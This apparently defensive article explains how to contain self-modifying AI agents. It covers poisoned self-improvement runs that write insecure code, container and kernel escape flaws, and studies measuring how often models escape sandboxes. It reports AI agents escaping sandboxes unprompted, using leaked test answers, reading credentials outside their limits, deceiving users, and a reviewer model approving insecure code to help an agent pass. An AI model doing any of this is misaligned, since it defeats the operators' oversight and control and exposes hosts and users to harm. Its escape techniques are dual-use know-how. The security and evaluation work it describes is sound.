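| HyperAgents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

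When the same systems evolved on a clean version of the benchmark from the start, none of their 30 solutions was insecure, so the fault came from the poisoned tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine had built itself a tool that produced insecure code. The other two systems had added instructions to their own prompts and then followed them where they did not apply. Contaminated agents also wrote insecure code in 10 to 15 of 15 attempts at larger programs in which fetching data was only a minor step, such as looking up a city's location.

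The attack has limits. The Darwin Gödel Machine is normally prompted to make general improvements rather than fix particular tasks, and in early trials that prompt produced nothing useful for the attack. Roesner and Kohno had to rewrite it, which the attacker in their scenario could not do. Even with the rewritten prompt, the system wrote only secure code when it used two other models, one of them Sonnet 4.5. Attempts to introduce some other kinds of flaw failed in early trials, and an attempt to plant a back door worked in only one run, where it appeared in 12 of 30 solutions. The attack works best when the insecure code is something programmers often write and causes no visible problem in normal use.

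The persistence results are more worrying because they suggest that time alone will not remove a fault. Clean tasks do not penalize the insecure code, so selection does not favor removing it. The general security benchmark included a task on this very fault, but its wording triggered the fault only about half the time, so the task did little to select against it. Only tasks written with knowledge of the poison had much effect, and a defender cannot write those before discovering the fault. Even with those tasks, only HyperAgents deleted the bad instruction entirely. The Self-Improving Coding Agent kept a conditional version of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its insecure tool alongside a new, secure one.

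Review by other models did not reliably stop the fault either. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's committee of three model-based reviewers approved the insecure instructions. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent described the behavior as bad security practice and proposed a milder version, but the committee only asked for simpler wording and the instruction remained. The researchers then added a reviewer whose only job was to veto insecure changes. It approved the first one, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, and half the agent's solutions on new tasks were insecure. It rejected the next insecure change, and all the solutions after that were safe. This was a single trial, but it shows that a reviewer that knows what the benchmark rewards can approve an insecure change to help the agent pass.

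### Taking a generation out of the container

Thompson's back door did not appear in the compiler's source code, but Roesner and Kohno planted their faults in the agents' prompts and tools, where a careful reader could find them. The best time to look is before a new generation is promoted to replace the version people use.

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually complete procedure for testing and deploying a program's changes to itself. The system lets OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, rewrite its own source code to fix failures found in users' conversations. A coding agent plans and makes the change, and both the plan and the code are reviewed. The new version then repeats the failed tasks in temporary containers cut off from the live assistant. If the results are good enough and the user approves, MOSS replaces the old container with a new one. It goes back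 to the last working version if the new one fails its health checks.

In a test on four tasks, the average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61. The new version had been built to fix those same four tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on others. The test also approved the change automatically instead of leaving the decision to a human.

Hidden tests are the usual way to tell general improvements from memorized ones. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), scaffolds evolved on one set of programming tasks did no better on average on another, where their success rate was 63.2% before and after evolution. By contrast, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent from its SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a benchmark it had not evolved on, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

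Hidden questions work less well if they come from the same benchmark as the visible ones. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark about US Treasury documents in which 95.2% of statements of units, such as "millions", come directly before a table. An agent that learns to look there will also do well on the hidden questions, but may fail on documents with a different layout. On a synthetic benchmark with the known shortcuts removed, a scaffold from an existing method scored 18.27%, while one that had to keep its gains as the researchers' system varied the format scored 38.30%. A similar comparison on real programming tasks gave a result in the same direction, but it used only 21 tasks, and the existing method's loss amounted to one task.

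Hidden tests also have to be kept out of the program's reach. While preparing their experiments, Roesner and Kohno found that HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine accidentally gave agents access to the tests and reference solutions for some tasks. Sonnet 4.5 found and used them in HyperAgents. The researchers fixed the leak, and HyperAgents' developers confirmed it. The older models in the original experiments may never have noticed the files.

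A separate scorer keeps a generation from changing its own result. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), the agent under test gets a fresh workspace, a copy of each task without the answers, and a scaffold it cannot alter. The final hidden tests start only after the system has chosen a scaffold, and their results never go back to the program that makes the changes. If they did, repeated attempts would gradually reveal the hidden tests. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* adds that a new version should be compared with an unchanged copy of its parent under the same conditions, and that any change to the scorer needs an independent test. Even a perfectly protected scorer would have given the poisoned agents full marks, because their insecure code passed the tests.

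Reviewing the differences between two versions can find faults that tests miss, including the deleted markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is also cheap to automate. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 86.7% of the planted bad edits, the highest rate in the audit by Wang and colleagues, at a cost of about 14 cents per code change. But the chance of a miss grows over a long run. If GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 13.3% chance of missing each bad edit, it would miss at least one of ten about 76% of the time. Wang and colleagues also report that the edits flagged in real systems often persisted in the lineage of the best agent. It therefore helps to compare the final version with the original as well as with its parent, since a fault introduced in generation 5 does not show up as a difference between generations 39 and 40.

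A person can reasonably read all of a small change, such as the 177 lines MOSS added across three files in its test. After 80 generations, the combined changes may be much larger, and many of the lines may be prompts whose effect is hard to predict. Some of the instructions in the poisoning study sounded conditional and might have seemed reasonable to a reviewer, but the agents applied them everywhere. A reviewer should therefore also run the new version on ordinary tasks and read the code that version writes.

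Rollback limits how long a bad version stays in use, provided someone notices that it is bad. MOSS checks a new version every five seconds and accepts it after three successful checks in a row, so it can finish within about 15 seconds. The checks show only that the program is running and responding, so an agent that writes insecure code can pass them. MOSS also carries the user's memory, settings and credentials over to the new version unchanged, but Cai and colleagues' rollback restores only the program. If the bad version has saved false information to its memory, the old version will inherit it. To undo that, the operator would need a separate copy of the data from before the change, and even this could not recall a message the assistant had already sent.

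### Whether isolation is to blame

All these are failures of testing, or of alignment, meaning that the system pursues something other than what its makers wanted, and the container is not to blame for them. Moving the Darwin Gödel Machine to a separate computer with no network would not have stopped an agent from deleting markers in its own code. Roesner and Kohno tested every candidate agent inside a Docker container, and the attack did not require escaping it.

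Isolation alone therefore cannot show that a program's score is real or that its code is safe to use. Two weeks without an escape are evidence only about what the program could reach during those two weeks. An operator has to test the score and the code separately, and good isolation makes those tests more reliable by keeping the answers and the scorer out of the program's reach.

The operator can also keep a promoted generation in a container and give it only the access its work requires. This limits the direct damage from a fault that every test missed. It offers much less protection when the program is a coding agent, because people run the code it writes on their own machines.

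## How do containers fail?

A container can fail because the operator gave the code too much access, because the software that creates containers has a flaw, or because the host's kernel has a flaw. iximiuz Labs' *Are user namespaces good for your health?* divides breakouts into these three groups, which is useful because the remedies differ. An operator can correct a bad setting in a minute but may have to wait weeks for a kernel fix.

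### Too much access

In a badly configured container, the kernel correctly enforces the settings that the operator chose, so no software update will help.

The extreme case is a privileged container, which can use the host's disks directly. Operators often choose privileged mode to get rid of a permission error. For example, if a generation needs to change its own network settings, privileged mode grants that right along with every other. Granting only the missing capability is safer, and having the controller change the settings from outside is safer still.

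A writable host folder is most dangerous when the host later runs code from it, because a generation can leave code there that will run outside the container. HyperAgents has this weakness. An operator can avoid it by always using a fresh container to run whatever a generation leaves in its output folder. If the host only reads the files as data, a generation can do little more than spoil its own results.

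A generation that can send requests to the Docker daemon can start a privileged container and so get all the access that its own container lacks. Mounting the daemon's socket as read-only doesn't prevent this, because a program can still send requests through it. If a generation needs other containers, for example to test candidates in a clean environment, it should request the test from the controller, and the controller should choose the settings.

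The controller can check for all three mistakes by reading each new container's settings from the daemon before it starts the generation. It should do this every time, because people loosen settings while debugging and forget to restore them.

### Flaws in the container software

Docker's daemon finishes creating a container by running runc, a small program that sets up the namespaces and limits and starts the first process. By default, runc runs as root on the host, and it has to handle files that the untrusted code may control, so bugs in it are dangerous.

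In February 2019, runc's maintainers disclosed a vulnerability, catalogued as CVE-2019-5736, that Adam Iwaniuk and Borys Poplawski had found. According to Unit 42's *Breaking out of Docker via runC* (2019), it affected Docker containers with default settings. Code running as root in a container could replace runc on the host and gain root there. The attack required somebody to start a container from a malicious image or run a new command in a container the attacker already controlled. Many controllers routinely do the second, because they keep one container open and send it commands. Docker released a fix the day the flaw was disclosed, and containers whose root account was not root on the host were never vulnerable to it.

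Three more runc flaws, disclosed on November 5, 2025, were harder to exploit. In *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, Sarai (2025) explains that each could allow a full escape by bypassing runc's restrictions on writing to special files that control kernel settings. All three depend on starting a container with custom mount settings, so a host that ran only trusted images was not at risk. CNCF (2025), the foundation behind many container projects, gives a shared service whose users can define their own containers as an example of a system at risk.

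A generation that only edits Python files in the operator's image could not have used these flaws. But a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building a Docker image, can also contain the necessary mount settings. Coding agents often write Dockerfiles, and a controller that built them on the host would have been exposed.

Mapping the container's root to an unprivileged host account blocks two of the three flaws. The third, CVE-2025-52881, redirects runc's own writes, so the best protection is rootless mode, where runc itself has fewer rights. AppArmor or SELinux alone would have stopped some attacks, but CVE-2025-52881 could bypass them. Sarai reports that LXC, on which LXD's containers depend, appears to have similar bugs, but LXC's developers do not count escapes from privileged containers as security flaws.

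The maintainers had warned software vendors privately on October 16, and fixes were ready when the details came out. Ubuntu announced its update in *USN-7851-1* (2025), dated November 4. Updating runc doesn't require a reboot, and a loop that creates a new container for each generation starts using the fixed version with the next generation.

### Flaws in the shared kernel

The kernel keeps copies of recently read files in memory to avoid rereading them from disk. Processes that read the same file get the same copy, even if they are in different containers. In 2022, the programmer Max Kellermann traced corrupted log files to a kernel flaw, later named Dirty Pipe, that let a program change the in-memory copy of a file it only had permission to read. Exploiting the flaw required no special rights, and researchers soon used it to escape from an ordinary container. Kernel developers had released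 a fix in February, about two weeks before Kellermann published the details.

Several flaws disclosed in the spring of 2026 let programs tamper with file copies in a similar way. The table lists them with three other kernel flaws from that year.

| Flaw | What the code needed | From an ordinary Docker container | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | A type of socket that Docker then allowed by default | Could change files as the host and other containers read them | Kernel source on April 1; distributions later |
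| Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284 and CVE-2026-43500) | Faulty network modules | Ubuntu considered an escape possible | Ubuntu kernel update, after disclosure on May 7 |
| Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) | Network administration rights, which a new user namespace can supply | Default filter blocks new user namespaces | Same Ubuntu update as Dirty Frag |
| CVE-2026-72018 | Network administration rights over the whole host | Out of reach without extra rights | July |
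| GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) | Ordinary threading calls | Escape to root on the host | Linux 7.1; some older versions still waiting in early July |
| CVE-2026-80521 | Sockets that programs on one machine use to communicate | Escape to root on the host | Kernel source on August 6; Ubuntu still waiting on September 23 |

Copy Fail is a vulnerability in the kernel's cryptography code. Docker (2026) warns that a change made through it can affect every container that uses the same file, including files in shared image layers. If the controller starts the scorer and the generations from the same image, they all read the same Python libraries. This is otherwise safe because the files are read-only, but a generation that exploited Copy Fail could change a library in memory and so affect the scorer.

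There is less evidence that Copy Fail led to a complete escape. Ubuntu's *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026) said that the bug might allow one, but that nobody had yet published an exploit for containers. Red Hat's *A practical look at what happens when kernel bugs meet containers* describes a test on OpenShift, the company's platform for running containers on many machines, in which the tester became root inside the container within seconds but could not get from there to the host. One person ran this test on one configuration, and noted that looser settings might have changed the result.

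Dirty Frag consists of two flaws, one in the code for encrypted network traffic and one in the code for a network file system. In *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations*, Stanescu (2026) again considered a container escape possible but knew of no public exploit for one. Fragnesia followed on May 13 and is in the same encryption modules. Stanescu (2026) writes in *Fragnesia Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* that operators who had disabled those modules because of Dirty Frag were already protected.

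Red Hat also tested Fragnesia on OpenShift in a default container, one running as root and a privileged one. The exploit failed in all three. It got furthest in the privileged container, where only SELinux stopped it. Docker's privileged mode turns off SELinux's restrictions, so privileged Docker containers don't have this protection.

NVD's *CVE-2026-72018 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, describes a missing size check that lets a program write outside the memory set aside for it. The security company XBOW found the flaw with an AI system. The affected code once ran only on IBM mainframes, but a recent redesign made it reachable on ordinary computers. Docker withholds the capability needed to exploit the flaw by default, so it mainly threatens containers that an operator has given extra rights. Red Hat's *Bug 2516386 (CVE-2026-72018)* (2026) rates it medium.

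GhostLock is more worrying for an ordinary container. ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw* reports that the flaw had been in the kernel since 2011 and that an exploit by Nebula Security, which discovered the flaw, works 97% of the time. The exploit needs no special rights or network access, so an operator could have followed all the usual advice about Docker settings and still been exposed.

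### Why several layers can fail at once

Namespaces, control groups, capabilities and AppArmor are all parts of one kernel, so they are not independent barriers. The kernel records each process's account and capabilities, and checks these records whenever the process makes a request. Code that gains control of the kernel's memory can change the records so that the kernel approves requests it should refuse. iximiuz Labs notes that attackers who exploit a kernel flaw usually end up as root on the host, even if their account in the container had few privileges.

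The protective code can also have flaws. Ubuntu's *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available* covers nine flaws that the security company Qualys found in AppArmor. Some let an ordinary local user remove security controls or become root.

Extra layers are most useful before a program reaches the faulty code. Fragnesia failed on OpenShift because the program could not get the rights it needed to reach the flaw. Layers can also help afterwards if the flaw gives only limited power. Copy Fail lets a program change copies of files, but in Red Hat's test the remaining restrictions kept the tester off the host. Those restrictions have little effect against a flaw like GhostLock, which lets an attacker run code in the kernel itself.

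### The trade-off in user namespaces

A user namespace, the kernel feature behind this account mapping, would have stopped the 2019 runc flaw and two of those from 2025. But it lets more programs reach parts of the kernel that used to be open only to the host's administrator.

Root in a user namespace can administer the resources that belong to that namespace. For example, it can set up a firewall for its own private network, which is harmless if the kernel's firewall code has no flaws. On many Linux systems, any user can create a user namespace and get these limited powers. An untrusted program can then make the kernel run complex networking code that was written with trusted administrators in mind.

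The Hacker News (2026) describes CVE-2026-23111 as a single wrong character in the kernel's firewall code, which an ordinary user could reach through a user namespace and exploit to become root on the host or break out of a container. Kernel developers corrected it on February 5, 2026, and working exploits followed in April and June. The published exploit for CVE-2026-53264, a flaw in the kernel's control of network traffic, also depends on user namespaces.

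According to iximiuz Labs, Edera, which sells a competing form of isolation based on virtual machines, estimates that user namespaces increase the amount of kernel code exposed to a container by more than 200%. The real increase depends on what the container is allowed to do.

An operator can keep most of the benefit of user namespaces while avoiding much of the extra kernel code they can expose. With Docker's remapping option, the daemon puts the container in a user namespace, but the container's root still lacks the network administration capability, and Docker's default filter stops programs in the container from creating more user namespaces. Dropping the remaining capabilities reduces the exposed code further.

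Root in a default LXD container can administer the container's own network, because a full Linux system relies on being able to do so. It may therefore reach a flaw in the firewall code that a program in a default Docker container cannot. LXD also turns off a limit on user namespaces across an Ubuntu host, so programs outside the containers may reach such flaws too. Docker's rootless mode carries a related risk, because the host must let the account that runs the daemon create user namespaces.

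### How long a fix takes to arrive

Kernel developers usually fix a flaw in the main version of the kernel first. Linux distributions such as Ubuntu then adapt the fix to the older versions they support, test it and release an update. The operator then has to install the update and restart the machine. The fix is public from the start, so an attacker can study it while most hosts are still vulnerable.

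The fix for Copy Fail entered the main Linux kernel on April 1, but CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026) reports that no distribution had released a corrected kernel when the flaw and an exploit became public on April 29. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned on May 1 that a working exploit was in the wild. Ubuntu released an update on the day of disclosure that disabled the faulty module, which protected users who installed it, but Docker's advice of May 27 reported that Ubuntu still had no corrected kernel.

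Fixes for other flaws were similarly delayed. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reports that CVE-2026-80521 was still unpatched in three long-term Ubuntu releases 48 days after the main kernel was fixed. By then, the security firm Depthfirst had published an exploit. For CVE-2026-53264, The Hacker News found several Ubuntu packages still vulnerable after 57 days, though Debian had fixed its supported stable releases.

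Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, studied 6,464 Linux kernel CVEs and found almost no link between a flaw's severity score and how quickly it was fixed. The age of the kernel version mattered more, with newer versions getting fixes sooner and older ones keeping more unresolved flaws. This is a good reason to run self-modifying programs on a recent kernel, although CVE-2026-72018 became a problem on ordinary computers only because of recent changes.

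A long experiment makes patching harder because a kernel update normally takes effect only after a restart. The main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine lasted about two weeks. A run of that length starting on April 29, 2026, would have spanned the disclosure of Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia. The controller should therefore be able to stop after any generation, save its archive and continue after a restart, so that the operator can patch the host without losing the run.

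### What a stricter filter can do

A seccomp filter can protect a container before a kernel fix arrives. For example, it can block the sockets used to reach the Copy Fail kernel bug. Docker had trouble adding that block, which shows that the method has limits.

Docker Engine 29.4.2 was the first version with the block. But a program can also open sockets through an older system call, and the filter cannot check which kind of socket that call requests. Docker therefore blocked the older call entirely, and many 32-bit programs lost their network connections. Version 29.4.3 allowed the call again and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux, which can check the type of socket when the kernel creates it. On a host that uses neither, the older route stays open until the operator updates the kernel.

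No practical filter would have stopped GhostLock, because ordinary programs depend on the threading calls it uses. CVE-2026-80521 is similarly hard to filter, because a lot of software uses the affected sockets. A strict filter reduces the number of kernel flaws a program can reach, but some will be in functions that any useful program needs.

Self-modification makes system calls harder to filter. An operator could record which calls the first generation makes and permit only those. If generation 30 then tries to run its tests in parallel, it might need a call that generation 1 never used, fail with a permission error and get a low score. The loop would discard a change that may have been an improvement. A strict filter is worth that risk, provided that the operator checks such failures by hand and doesn't let the controller loosen the filter automatically.

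### The dispute over containers as a security boundary

In September 2026, the security firm Depthfirst said that containers are "no longer a security boundary" and recommended running untrusted code in microVMs. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that the firm counted 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year. Depthfirst argues that distributions fix them too slowly and that AI models can now turn a newly disclosed flaw into an exploit almost at once. The firm sells AI-based security services, so it has a commercial interest in making the problem look urgent.

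The number of vulnerabilities is poor evidence for this conclusion. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, so the team that assigns CVE numbers is deliberately overcautious and gives one to "any bugfix that they identify". LWN, a news site about Linux development, says this wording has misled people, because the team numbers only flaws that pose a possible security risk. Even then, a flaw may be in a driver for hardware that the host doesn't have, or may only crash the machine. Few of the 5,976 vulnerabilities are likely to allow an escape from a container.

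The count has also risen because people are looking harder. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities fixed in each kernel release rose from about 500 to more than 1,500 by version 7.2, that AI tools found most of the recent ones, and that the great majority are minor or affect obsolete code. Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That’s a Good Thing* (2026) gives a count of 2,308 for the first half of the year. If the two counts are comparable, about 3,700 more followed in less than three months. Most of these bugs were presumably in the kernel before anyone reported them, so the kernel did not become three times as dangerous in 2026. Installing the fixes makes a host safer than it was, but publishing them also gives attackers thousands of hints about weaknesses in unpatched hosts.

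Depthfirst's conclusion is better supported than its number. If only one in a thousand of those flaws allowed an escape from an ordinary container, there would still be about six, and an attacker needs only one that the operator has not yet patched. GhostLock and CVE-2026-80521 are real examples of flaws that allow an escape. Rory McCune, a container security specialist, had reached much the same view in June. In *Do Containers Still Contain?* (2026), McCune advises against relying on a container at all where an attacker might run code inside it. McCune had used an AI model to turn a published kernel flaw into a working escape for $13.

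Red Hat's tests, by contrast, show that careful settings can stop particular exploits even on a vulnerable kernel, though Red Hat sells the container platform that passed the tests. They do not show that the same settings would stop an exploit like GhostLock, which needs none of the rights that those settings remove. A virtual machine is not immune either, as iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes, but code in one can directly reach much less of the host's kernel.

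An ordinary container with sensible limits still stops a runaway loop or a misdirected deletion, and neither is very likely to exploit a kernel flaw by chance. The warning that containers are "no longer a security boundary" is therefore too sweeping for accidental mistakes. It is much closer to the truth for code that deliberately tries to escape, especially on a host that is weeks behind on its kernel updates.

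## Can AI models escape from containers?

In the system card for its o1 models, OpenAI (2024) describes a security exercise in which a model found a Docker interface left open by mistake and used it to finish the task. We can learn little from one incident about how often models could do this. Marchand and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured it with SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks in which a model tries to get out of a container.

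### SandboxEscapeBench

The researchers planted a known weakness in each task, and a model succeeds if it reads a particular file on the host. Four of the weaknesses are in orchestration software, which manages containers across many machines. Eight are in the settings or software that create a container, and six are in the kernel. The "host" is a virtual machine, so a model that gets out of the container is still cut off from the computer underneath. The scorer accepts only the exact text in the file, so a model's claim of success doesn't count. DeepSeek-R1 submitted an average of 21 wrong answers per attempt and often reported that it had succeeded.

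A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long each would take a professional who knows about container escapes. Most level 1 tasks would take less than ten minutes, and level 5 tasks one to two hours. Each model had five attempts at each task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 succeeded in every attempt at levels 1 and 2, which include privileged containers and an exposed Docker daemon. Both succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and the researchers reported no successes at levels 4 and 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

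These results were soon out of date. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and it solved every task at least once in five attempts. The table gives success rates per attempt from the paper's full results. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit for the other three models, so the higher limit may explain some of their advantage.

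| Difficulty | Tasks | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 0% | 41% | 41% | 69% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 14% | 33% | 47% | 87% |
| All | 18 | 18% | 49% | 52% | 66% | 64% | 84% |

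The paper gives three overall success figures for Opus 4.5. The full results imply 44 successes in 84 usable attempts, or 52%. The first results give 49%, which matches counting the six missing attempts as failures. A later passage gives the success rate per attempt as 56%, but this is probably the share of tasks Opus 4.5 solved at least once (10 of 18). If so, it is the right figure to compare with Mythos Preview's 100%. The full results also include two successes by Opus 4.5 on a level 5 task, although the main text reports none.

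Mythos Preview did worse at level 4 than at level 5. Level 4 has only two tasks, both about orchestration. The difficulty ratings also estimate how long a human would need, which may not reflect how hard a task is for a model.

### Larger budgets and repeated attempts

The success rate $S$ rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tokens $T$ that a model could use:

$$S(T) \approx a + b\log_{10} T.$$

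Going from 25,000 to 250,000 tokens helped about as much as going from 250,000 to 2.5 million. This is an average over many tasks, and a model may be completely unable to exploit a particular weakness until its token budget is large enough. On one task, the successful attempts all used similar numbers of tokens, which suggests that a model needs one long enough attempt. On another, the numbers varied widely, so several short attempts may work as well as a long one.

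A spending cap on each generation helps when an escape needs one long attempt, but it does much less against many short ones. The cap would also have to be very low, since a typical attempt costs one dollar and the Infinity Machine's default cap of $4 per run would cover it.

Five attempts are too few to show that a model can't exploit a weakness. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, it has a 77% chance of failing all five. But if 80 generations each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%.

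In the longer runs, models sometimes broke their own sandbox while trying to escape. Marchand and colleagues found this in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, so its 84% success rate may understate what it can do. They count a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would attract attention and stop the agent. In a self-modification loop, however, a crash may look routine. Nearly half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's generations could no longer edit code, for example. A controller that automatically restarts crashed containers would give the model another try. On a host without an outer virtual machine, a kernel crash could also take down the controller and every other container.

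### Instructions to escape

SandboxEscapeBench measures whether models can escape when instructed to. The prompt set escape as the goal and told each model that it was helping an ethical security company and could do anything necessary. Nobody was monitoring the container for attacks, so the models did not have to avoid detection.

According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, every successful breakout in the first round used an already public weakness, so careful configuration and timely updates would have removed that weakness.

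Patching is a less reliable defense against the newest models. News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to exceed the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. One way to meet that threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model that can do this doesn't need the operator to have missed an update. In July 2026, OpenAI's models used an unknown flaw to leave a test environment, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

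### Escapes that nobody asked for

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked at unprompted behavior in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The accompanying catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly went against their users' intentions. It excludes tests designed to provoke bad behavior. METR took 18 cases from its own evaluations and 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's. Companies supplied the other two anonymously.

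The Decoder notes that the 44 cases include sandbox escapes, but METR doesn't count them separately. The total doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests. METR also can't rule out worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious steps to gain long-term power. A self-modifying program can be a problem without seeking such power, because its controller constantly gives it hard tasks and rewards it for finishing them.

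Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. But METR found none in which the agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is a good reason to keep the record outside the container, as the Infinity Machine does, and to check it during the run.

Later reports describe similar behavior. In *ClawsBench* (2026), agents given ordinary office tasks also probed the system testing them. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, reports that an internal OpenAI model looked for another way onto the internet after its sandbox's connection failed. Failures like that are common when a program keeps rewriting its own code, so a self-modification loop may give a model many occasions to look for a way around an obstacle.

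### Siren

Anthropic's Siren test is the best measurement so far of models' willingness to escape. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine work in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful left outside. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes more than 1,700 scenarios based on 26 sandboxes, which ranged from light separation to full virtual machines. The weaknesses were easy to find, so the test mainly measured whether the model chose to use them. Some tasks could not be finished inside the sandbox. Some instructions stressed urgency or thoroughness, but none gave permission to leave.

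The four most recent models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, looked or tried to reach outside the sandbox in 21–32% of scenarios. In 0.6–1.6% of scenarios, they misused what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* gives higher misuse rates for two earlier models, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. In a typical case, the agent read a login credential outside the sandbox and used it to run a command, having concluded that its task allowed this.

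The scenarios were built to tempt the models, so these rates do not estimate how often escapes happen in real use. The recent models also raised the possibility that a scenario was a test 43–67% of the time, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. Anthropic can't tell whether suspecting a test made the models more careful. If it did, some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

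Describing the sandbox and stating six rules in the model's instructions reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68–96%. One rule was to stop and report when the task needed access that the model didn't have. With these instructions, the recent models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did so in almost a quarter. These rules worked much better than most of the written prohibitions that Hossain and Mahmud tested, though the tasks and models were different.

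A later generation can delete such rules if they are in the scaffold, so the relay that forwards model calls could add them to every request instead. A generation could still write instructions that contradict the rules, so the container's limits would remain necessary.

Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox, which lowered the rate of reaching outside it by 7 to 33 percentage points. DARWIN's file for requesting new resources might also help, because it gives a model a permitted option when it gets stuck. When Anthropic combined the rules and reporting tools with a filter that checked each command before it ran, misuse fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. Infobae notes that Anthropic had tuned the filter on the same scenarios, so it may miss more misuse in new ones.

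### Many generations and new models

In a self-modification loop, an escape can also spread. If it raises the score, perhaps by revealing the answers to hidden tests, the controller will tend to select that generation as a parent, and its descendants may repeat the escape.

Even a failed escape attempt can help later generations. With budgets below 100,000 tokens, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 escaped much more readily when Marchand and colleagues told them which weakness a container had. With more tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. If a generation finds a weakness, fails to exploit it and describes it in a log, the next generation may read that log and start with the same kind of hint. When the controller detects an escape attempt, it should therefore stop the whole loop, rather than discard only the generation responsible, so that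 somebody can fix the weakness and remove the notes.

Replacing the language model can change the risk even if the scaffold and container stay the same. The number of escape tasks solved at least once rose from 10 with Opus 4.5 to all 18 with Mythos Preview, which was announced less than five months after Opus 4.5 was released. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace.

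A newer model isn't always more likely to escape. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its attempts on SandboxEscapeBench, well below GPT-5's rate, and in 92% of its failures it gave up before using all its tokens. On Siren, Mythos 5.2 misused outside resources far less often than Mythos 5. *ScopeBench* (2026) measured ability and obedience separately by giving agents 30 tasks with and without stated limits. Success rates ranged from 12.2% to 81.1%, and agents broke the limits in an estimated 13.3% to 65.6% of runs. The two rates did not consistently rise and fall together, so an operator can't infer from a model's skill how well it will respect a boundary.

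For a long run, the operator should specify the exact model version, because a general name such as "latest" may switch to a different model partway through. Before changing models, the operator should update the host and repeat the harmless test of forbidden actions. The operator should also review the archive of earlier generations, since a tool that a weaker model wrote and barely used may be much more useful to its replacement.

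## What if the container holds but a service it can reach does not?

A self-modifying program may need to install software or call a language model, so the operator lets it contact one service and blocks the rest of the network. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI used such a service to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The permitted service

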